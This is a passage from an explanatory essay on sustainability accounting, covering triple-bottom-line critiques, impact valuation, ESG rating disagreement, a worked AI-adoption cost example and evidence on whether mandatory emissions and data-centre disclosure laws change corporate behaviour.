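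Pava also suggested that people used the term ironically or subversively, to turn the language of accountants against a narrow concern with profit. MacDonald and Norman doubted this. Shell, Dow Chemical and AT&T had all used the phrase in their publications, and it seems unlikely that they meant to subvert capitalism. MacDonald later complained in *Substance, Not Slogans* (Business Ethics Blog, 2009) of still knowing of no published reply to the critique except Pava's.

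### Milne and Gray on ecological limits

The accounting professors Markus Milne and Rob Gray have a different objection, which would apply even if every company could calculate all three results. They argue that most businesses probably make the world less sustainable, and that a triple bottom line is very unlikely to show by how much. A company's account covers only that company, but the condition of a river or the climate depends on the combined effects of what everyone does.

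Suppose three data centres each take 3 million litres a day from a river that can lose only 6 million a day without shrinking. If each cuts its use by 10%, all three can report an improvement, but together they still take 8.1 million litres a day and the river keeps shrinking. Each report would show this only if it included the river's limit and the amount the other two sites take.

Elkington largely agreed with the two professors. In his reply, *The triple bottom line a very neat idea* (Elkington, 2015), he wrote that accounting and reporting by business could not solve the problems people had created for themselves.

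### Elkington's recall

Three years later, Elkington (2018), in *25 Years Ago I Coined the Phrase “Triple Bottom Line”*, announced a "recall" of the idea, as a carmaker recalls a faulty model. He complained that accountants and reporting consultants had taken it over and diluted it. Companies published thousands of reports a year, but it was far from clear that anyone combined the data in a way that helped governments or managers. Executives would "move heaven and earth" to meet a profit target but rarely did the same for people or the planet. Companies could also use the bewildering number of later frameworks as an excuse to do nothing.

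Elkington said he had meant to change capitalism, not just accounting. He wanted companies to track the economic, social and environmental value they created or destroyed, and unsustainable industries to shrink. As a minimum, he endorsed a rule from Patrick Thomas, the former head of the German chemicals company Covestro, that a company should make progress on two of the three dimensions without making the third worse.

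Thomas's rule requires no adding up, because a gain in profit can never make up for a loss elsewhere. Applied strictly, though, it would forbid almost everything. The insurer's model causes about a tonne of emissions a year, so the insurer would fail even if the model doubled the company's profits and improved the treatment of every customer. Someone therefore has to decide how small a harm must be before the rule ignores it.

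### Puma's environmental profit and loss account

Other people have tried to supply the missing unit by putting a price on each kind of harm. The sportswear company PUMA (2011) published the best-known early example, which valued the environmental damage from its business in 2010 at €145 million:

| Harm | Value |
|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | €47 million |
| Water use | €47 million |
| Land use | €37 million |
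| Air pollution | €11 million |
| Waste | €3 million |

The accounting firm PwC priced the greenhouse gases at €66 a tonne, and the research firm Trucost priced the water at an average of €0.81 per cubic metre, according to the trade news site SGB Online. Puma could then see that its own offices, shops and warehouses caused only €8 million of the damage, while producing raw materials such as leather and cotton caused €83 million. Even if the prices are rough, such an account can be a great help to a company deciding whether to start with its own operations or its raw materials.

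The total is much less reliable than the ranking. Puma's carbon price came to about $88 a tonne at the time, less than half the $190 that the EPA later used. For the same emissions, the EPA's price would have raised the greenhouse gas line to about €102 million and the total to about €200 million, almost as much as Puma's net profit of €202 million that year.

Puma also planned to value its social effects, and then to offset the benefits of its jobs, wages and taxes against the harm, the German broadcaster DW reported. Using a common unit this way is risky. Wages in a German office do nothing for a village whose river a tannery has polluted, but they could hide the pollution in a single total.

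Puma's parent company said it would extend the method to its luxury and sports brands by 2015. Few other companies copied it. Gray recalled that Jochen Zeitz, who had led the project at Puma, admitted at a conference in Edinburgh that the account had not caught on.

### Harvard's impact-weighted accounts

Harvard Business School started a broader attempt, the Impact-Weighted Accounts Project, in 2019. The Skoll Centre's *Re-evaluating Investment Risk & Return* describes the project's method in two stages. An accountant estimates how a company's activities change people's well-being, then converts the change into money according to how much the people affected value it. For example, if a factory's smoke makes 100 people ill, the accountant might add up their medical bills, their lost earnings and what they would have paid to stay healthy.

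The last of those figures is lower for poor people because they can afford to pay less. An accountant who used it without adjustment would make pollution look cheaper in a poor district than in a rich one. Using the same value for everyone avoids this, but that is a moral choice that cannot be derived from market prices.

The project's spin-off, the International Foundation for Valuing Impacts, or IFVI (2022), took over developing standard methods and prices. In October 2024 it released methods for valuing air pollution, land use, waste and water pollution. They cover more than 430 types of impact in over 268 countries and regions, according to IFVI's *Impact accounting leader release revolutionizes accounting for sustainability in financial terms* (2024). These methods would help the insurer with some of its environmental lines, but the release did not include a price for a lost job.

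At the end of 2025 the foundation merged into the Capitals Coalition, a network that promotes this kind of accounting. An independent Impact Value Standards Board now sets the rules, as the Capitals Coalition's *Impact valuation* explains. In July 2026 the board, chaired by the Harvard professor George Serafeim, was consulting on a draft method for waste, according to the Capitals Coalition's *Leaders Interview* (2026). Companies now have far more prices to choose from than Puma did, but the standards are unfinished.

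### How far ESG ratings disagree

ESG rating agencies already combine hundreds of facts about a company into one score for investors, which is close to what Norman and MacDonald thought impossible. If people broadly agreed on how to do this, different agencies would give the same company similar scores.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two sets of ratings move together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. For credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will repay, the correlation is 0.99. The agencies agreed more about the environment (0.53 on average) than about social matters (0.42) or governance (0.30).

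To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and divided the disagreement into three parts:

- **Measurement (56%):** agencies used different indicators for the same thing. One might judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover, another by the number of lawsuits.
- **Scope (38%):** agencies considered different things. One might include lobbying and another leave it out.
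- **Weight (6%):** agencies gave the same things different importance.

Much of the 38% may also come from disagreement about what matters, because leaving lobbying out of a score is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The result therefore counts less than it first appears to against Norman and MacDonald, who blamed values more than facts. The choice of indicator also depends partly on values. An insurer that stops hiring and lets its claims department shrink may have low staff turnover, so an agency that relies on turnover would give it a good score for conduct that denied young applicants the chance of a job.

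The percentages also depend on how the researchers sorted the indicators. Berg and colleagues note that if they had matched only identical indicators, the agencies would have shared none, and scope would have explained all the disagreement. They got similar results with another set of categories, so the 56% is probably not just a result of the categories they chose.

The ratings also showed a "rater effect", in which an agency that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. Some analysts may form a general impression of a company and let it influence their scores in each category.

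The ratings were from 2014, but the results were similar for 2017 with five of the agencies. Berg (2025), in a later article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, expects the disagreement to last because ESG has no single measurable outcome. No later event can confirm a company's score for social conduct in the way that repayment of a loan can confirm a lender's judgement of a borrower.

### The insurer's total

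The insurer can try to add up its results for the first year after the job cuts. Carbon is the easiest to price. The insurer's 10 million short requests use 2.4 MWh of electricity, which causes 0.96 tonnes of emissions at 0.4 kg per kWh. At the EPA's figure of $190 a tonne, those emissions cost about $180.

The 15 posts lost to AI have no market price, so suppose that each costs the person who would have held it $30,000, or six months' pay at $60,000 a year. The table adds the insurer's own gains and uses the prices for water and air pollution from earlier examples:

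| Line | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Staff costs saved | 15 × $60,000 | +$900,000 |
| Paid for the model | 10 million × 2 cents | −$200,000 |
| Carbon | 0.96 tonnes × $190 | −$180 |
| Air pollution | 2,400 kWh × 3.8 cents | −$90 |
| Cooling water | 2,600 litres × $2 per thousand | −$5 |
| Lost jobs | 15 × $30,000 | −$450,000 |
| Wrongly refused claims | Not known | – |
| Total | | about +$249,700 |

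The model seems to have done more good than harm, but that result depends on counting a loss of $30,000 per job. If the workers found equally good work within a month, the loss would be nearer $5,000 per job and the total would rise to about $625,000. If they earned 25% less for six years, as displaced workers in Pennsylvania still did in the sixth year, the loss would be $90,000 per job and the total would fall to about −$650,000. The total becomes negative when the loss exceeds roughly $46,700 per job. Doubling the carbon price would lower the total by only $180.

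The insurer has thus measured its smallest costs fairly well but guessed the cost that determines the result. More precise electricity data would not help, because the carbon would cost only about $7,000 even if agents handled 1% of the requests and the higher metered figure applied.

The total also gives the insurer a strange incentive to cut jobs. Each lost job is counted as a $30,000 cost to someone but saves the insurer $60,000, so it improves the total by $30,000. A manager whose bonus depended on the total would therefore gain by cutting more jobs. If the insurer had cut only five jobs because of AI, its total would have been about −$50,000.

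If the model wrongly refuses a claim for $20,000, the customer loses $20,000 and the insurer keeps it. The two amounts cancel out, so the refusal changes the total only through any distress or further costs to the customer. Norman and MacDonald's point about duties applies here, because the insurer owes that customer the money whatever the model did for everyone else.

### Separate minimums or published weights

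The insurer could instead keep separate accounts and set minimum standards for each, and a large profit would not excuse missing any of them. It might require that the model wrongly refuse no greater a share of claims than the insurer's staff did, that a person check every refusal, and that energy use per request stay below a fixed level.

The MultiCapital Scorecard (2015) similarly compares a company's financial, social and environmental performance with external limits, based on what the resources it depends on can bear. In Trellis, a sustainability news site, a writer from the consultancy Deloitte presented a related method as an answer to Norman and MacDonald, saying the methodology they had found missing in 2004 now existed.

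Such a method partly answers Milne and Gray's objection. In the river example, each data centre could have a limit of 2 million litres a day, which all three would exceed by using 2.7 million each. But someone still has to decide how to share the water. Equal shares favour the smallest site, and shares based on past use favour whoever arrived first. A natural limit is also much harder to find for job losses than for a river.

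Minimums don't help anyone choose between companies that meet them. Norman and MacDonald saw this limit in the Global Reporting Initiative, which they thought could identify the worst companies but not guide the best. A buyer who has to rank several models might therefore want a score with published weights. Suppose model A scores 90 on environmental results and 40 on social results, and model B scores 50 and 70. With equal weights, A ranks first, by 65 to 60. If social results count for 60%, B ranks first, by 62 to 60. If each result must be at least 50, A is excluded whatever the weights.

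Publishing the weights would let a buyer who disagrees with them recalculate the score. It would not remove most of the disagreement that Berg and colleagues found, because the agencies would still choose different indicators. Berg and colleagues could reproduce the agencies' ratings fairly closely with simple weighted sums, so outsiders could already largely infer the weights. A buyer would learn more if agencies also published the facts behind each score. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) warn that forcing all agencies to use one formula would fix an imperfect measure in place and let companies manipulate it.

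Separate accounts with minimums are the better choice for the insurer. It can still use prices to compare similar harms, such as the carbon and air pollution from two providers' data centres, because a rough price is unlikely to hide a wrong to one person behind a gain to another in such cases. The insurer should not set the minimums alone, since it would be tempted to choose ones it already meets. Its regulator could set the minimum for wrongly refused claims after hearing from customers, who would be harmed if it were too lax.

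## Whether compulsory disclosure changes what companies do

Separate accounts for profit, people and the environment do little good if everyone ignores them. The AI reporting laws are too new to show whether they will change what companies do. New Jersey's first site reports should appear in late December 2026, and the first EU labels are due in August 2027. But governments have long made other industries disclose their emissions, chemicals or energy use, and economists have measured the effects.

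Most of these studies compare companies covered by a reporting law with similar companies elsewhere, before and after the law takes effect. If the first group cut its emissions by 12% and the second by 4%, the law's estimated effect is a fall of about 8%, because 0.88 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.92. Anything else that affected only one group would look like an effect of the law.

### How much companies cut

Since 2013, British listed companies have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies in other western European countries from 2009 to 2018. The British companies' direct emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others, and their gross margins did not change significantly. The study left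 out power stations because Britain also raised the carbon price for them in 2013.

An 8% fall is surprising, because anyone could already look up the emissions of each company's factories in the register of the EU's carbon market. The new law mainly made companies add up the figures and put the total where investors would see it. The register's figures also make the study more reliable, because independent verifiers checked them in the same way before and after the law. But 24 companies is a small group, and other events in Britain, such as the Brexit vote, could explain part of the difference.

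Other studies of the same law differ on how much emissions fell. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) found that they fell by about 16%. *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?* (Witney, 2026), a review of the British evidence, cites a 2018 study of 139 companies that found only limited evidence of large cuts. Witney concludes that companies probably made a significant one-off reduction that lasted, but that the studies do not prove the law caused it.

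The United States began requiring similar disclosure in 2010 through the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which covers most sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared American industrial sites with Canadian ones, many of which had been publishing their emissions for years. After the EPA published the first American figures in January 2012, emissions from the American sites fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones. Lower production does not seem to explain the fall, because emissions per unit of output fell by about 7%, though Tomar had to estimate output using data on other pollutants.

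Several American cities require owners of large buildings to report their energy use, a duty closer to the one data centre operators have. Karen Palmer and Margaret Walls studied office buildings in Austin, New York, San Francisco and Seattle in *Does Information Provision Shrink the Energy Efficiency Gap?* (2015). They found that the laws reduced spending on utilities by about 3%, and thought the main reason was that owners had started watching their energy use more closely. Data centre operators probably have less to gain from watching theirs more closely, because electricity is already one of their largest bills.

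### Emissions that moved out of sight

A company can improve its published figures by moving pollution to places where it does not have to report it. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, looked for this among American power stations from 2004 to 2018. They could do so because official data covered both the large plants that had to join the reporting program and the small ones that did not.

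Plants in the reporting program cut their emissions per megawatt-hour by 7% relative to plants outside it. But when a company owned both kinds, the emission rate at its plants outside the program rose by 25% to 56% relative to plants whose owners did not report at all. Yang and colleagues found no significant reduction across all of the companies' plants. They concluded that companies had shifted emissions to the plants that did not have to report, and recommended reporting rules without thresholds.

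The evidence for the shift is weaker than the evidence for the 7% cut. It comes from 407 yearly observations of companies, and the lower estimate of 25% is only weakly significant. Natural gas also became much cheaper in these years, which may have affected large coal plants differently from small ones. Still, Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study of whole firms. Firms in the program lowered their carbon intensity more than other firms did, but did not cut their total emissions more.

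Data centre operators could try the same thing. California's energy law applies only to data centres of 10 MW or more, so an operator could run inference at several 9 MW sites and file no energy reports. Training a large model this way would be more awkward, because it needs many chips close together. The EU's 500 kW threshold is much harder to avoid by splitting sites, and New Jersey's law covers almost every site.

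Companies can also move emissions between scopes, for example by switching off a factory's own generator and buying electricity instead. Downar and colleagues counted only Scope 1, so part of the 8% fall could be emissions that moved to power stations. Witney found no British evidence on whether emissions from suppliers and customers fell. A cross-country study by Tan, Luo and Su, *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, found lower Scope 3 emissions, which suggests that companies were not simply shifting emissions to their suppliers. It also found that the effect of disclosure depended heavily on the country.

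### Who acted on the figures

The clearest evidence of why disclosure works comes from fracking, in which companies pump fluid underground at high pressure to release oil and gas. From about 2010, many American states made companies publish each new well's location, its operator and the chemicals in the fluid. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, studied 154,324 wells in 16 states and 325,351 water-quality measurements taken between 2006 and 2019.

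Wastewater from these wells contains a lot of bromide, chloride, barium and strontium. Bonetti and colleagues compared the levels of these salts in rivers and streams near fracking with levels in neighbouring river basins without fracking. After the disclosure laws took effect, levels near fracking fell by 9% to 14%, although the result for bromide was generally not statistically significant. Another version of the study, *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (2023), gives a range of 9% to 17%.

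These measurements came from water monitoring stations, so more favourable reporting by operators could not explain the improvement. The timing also fits. Salt levels usually jump between 91 and 180 days after drilling starts, when a well brings up large amounts of wastewater, and these jumps became 22% smaller. Operators had fewer spills, while production from the wells they drilled did not change. Salt levels did not fall significantly where there was only conventional drilling, which the new rules did not cover.

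Pressure from local people seems to have helped improve water quality. After the disclosure laws took effect, local newspapers wrote more about fracking's environmental effects, more people volunteered for groups that opposed it, and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in counties that had a local newspaper or environmental group. It improved even though nobody could tell from a polluted stream which company was to blame. People living near several data centres on one river would face the same problem.

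Managers of American industrial sites appear to have responded to disclosure by comparing their sites with their rivals'. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. Sites that the published figures showed to be dirtier than their peers made larger cuts afterwards, and differences in emissions within industries shrank by 20% to 31%. The program helped by publishing details down to individual boilers and furnaces, which engineers could learn from. The cuts were also larger in states whose senators supported action on climate change, so managers may also have been preparing for stricter laws.

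Nobody knows who put pressure on companies under the British law. Institutional investors sold some of their shares in high emitters, but Witney found no proof that this led companies to cut emissions.

### Which AI and data centre rules could work

In these cases, the figures were public and comparable across companies or sites, and somebody had both a reason and the means to respond. The right level of detail depended on who was responding. Investors could use a company total, but neighbours needed information about the well near their stream. None of the studies tested these conditions separately, which makes them a reasonable guide but not a proven one.

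| Rule | Comparable figures | What the public sees | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey's law | Same items for every site | Each site's energy and water use | Neighbours, journalists, rivals, regulator |
| EU label, from 2027 | Same scale for every site | Each site's grades | Customers, lenders, rivals |
| EU database | Same measures, but many sites missing | National and EU totals | Regulators |
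| California's energy law | Same measures for every site | Anonymised totals | Energy Commission |
| California's water laws | No common public record | Probably only what people request | Cities, water suppliers |
| EU AI Act, energy use of models | No common method yet | Nothing | Regulators |
| H.R. 9183 (proposed) | EPA would set the method | Each site's report, without trade secrets | Neighbours, rivals, EPA |

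New Jersey's law comes closest to meeting all the conditions. The EU label should help customers and encourage operators to compare themselves with others, but it is little help to neighbours because it leaves out total water and electricity use.

The EU database and California's energy law resemble the American program in 2010 and 2011, when sites reported to the EPA but the public could not see the figures. Tomar found no significant fall in emissions in those years. That finding relies on estimates of what the sites emitted before 2010, so it is less certain than the 7.9% figure. It still suggests that laws that keep site figures secret may do little to change what companies do, unless regulators use the figures to set limits or charges.

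The AI Act does not let customers compare the energy use of two models, so on this evidence it is unlikely to change which models companies build or buy.

Disclosure may reduce water use more than electricity use. The 100 MW site in the earlier examples spends about 40 times as much on electricity as on water, so its operator already has a strong reason to save electricity but little reason to save water. Water use is also a local issue, as it was with fracking, and people who share a reservoir with the site can object to the next building permit.

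### Early signs from data centres

A few cases suggest that publication can affect what companies do. Officials in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, went to court to stop The Oregonian newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centres used. They gave up in December 2022. The records showed that Google had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, nearly three times as much as it had used five years earlier. At about the same time, Google began publishing yearly water use for individual sites. Its expansion in The Dalles still went ahead, so the clearest change was in what Google published.

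Disclosure may have led Google to change the design of a data centre it planned near Montevideo, Uruguay. Daniel Pena, a researcher, took legal action to obtain the figures for the site and learned that it would use 7.6 million litres of water a day. The figure became public during a severe drought in 2023, and Google later switched the design to air cooling. The drought alone might have forced the change, but the figure gave protesters something specific to object to.

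Other companies have become more secretive. Luccioni and colleagues found that the share of new AI models with published energy or emissions figures peaked in 2022 and then fell. Technology companies also lobbied successfully for the EU's confidentiality clause. They may have been protecting business secrets, but they would have had less reason to lobby if they had expected nobody to react to the figures. Yang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the power companies, which would hardly have moved emissions to other plants if publication had done them no harm.

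Voluntary reports are a poor substitute for compulsory ones. In *Whether voluntary GHG disclosure could help improve subsequent GHG performance*, Li, Li and colleagues found that companies in developed economies often disclosed more in order to mask worsening emissions.

The effect of the new data centre laws will be hard to measure, because researchers need figures from before a law took effect and from places without one. New Jersey's reports will provide neither. Electricity and water companies have the necessary meter records, and a state could let researchers use them in confidence. Without those records, people will see whether sites with published figures became more or less efficient, but not whether the change would have happened without the law.

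### A first step or a substitute

Disclosure is cheap compared with the harm it could prevent. An 8% cut at the 100 MW site, if possible, would avoid about 28,000 of its 350,000 tonnes of emissions a year, preventing about $5.3 million of harm at the EPA's $190 a tonne. A cut of less than 0.1% would cover the cost of a $50,000 yearly report. Neither Downar and colleagues nor Tomar found a significant change in companies' gross margins. Williams (2025) surveys British and American research in *Does Climate Disclosure Work to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* and calls for "cautious optimism".

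But if data centres' electricity use kept growing at 2025's rate of 17% a year, the growth would cancel a one-off 8% saving in about six months. Witney thinks the British companies probably made the easiest cuts first, and warns against assuming that more disclosure will keep producing cuts.

Critics go further and say that disclosure replaces stronger measures. Witney reports that some see it as a distraction used by companies that want to avoid regulation. The American program gives these critics some support. Congress funded it when a national carbon price seemed likely, and the EPA intended the reported figures to guide future climate policy. The carbon price never came, but companies kept reporting. Reporting did not necessarily prevent a carbon price, however, and Tomar lists other explanations, including high unemployment and lobbying by large emitters.

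The two views are partly compatible. If managers cut emissions partly because they expected stricter laws, as Tomar's results suggest, disclosure works better when a government might pass such laws. A reporting law would lose some of its effect if politicians planned no further rules. Reporting can also delay stronger rules, as when trade associations asked the European Commission to wait for several years of better data before working on minimum standards. A government could prevent this by setting a date for the standards in the same law that requires the reports.

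Governments can also withdraw disclosure rules. *Climate Disclosure in Retreat* (Columbia Law School, June 2026) describes emissions disclosure rules as in retreat at every level of American government. A proposed federal rule would in effect end the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, according to *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (Barrett, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026). This would affect data centres that generate their own power. A gas plant that emits 0.5 kg per kWh reaches the program's threshold of 25,000 tonnes a year at an average output of less than 6 MW, so the plants now being built beside large AI sites would be well above it. If the program ends, people living nearby could lose a public record of those emissions just as such plants become common.
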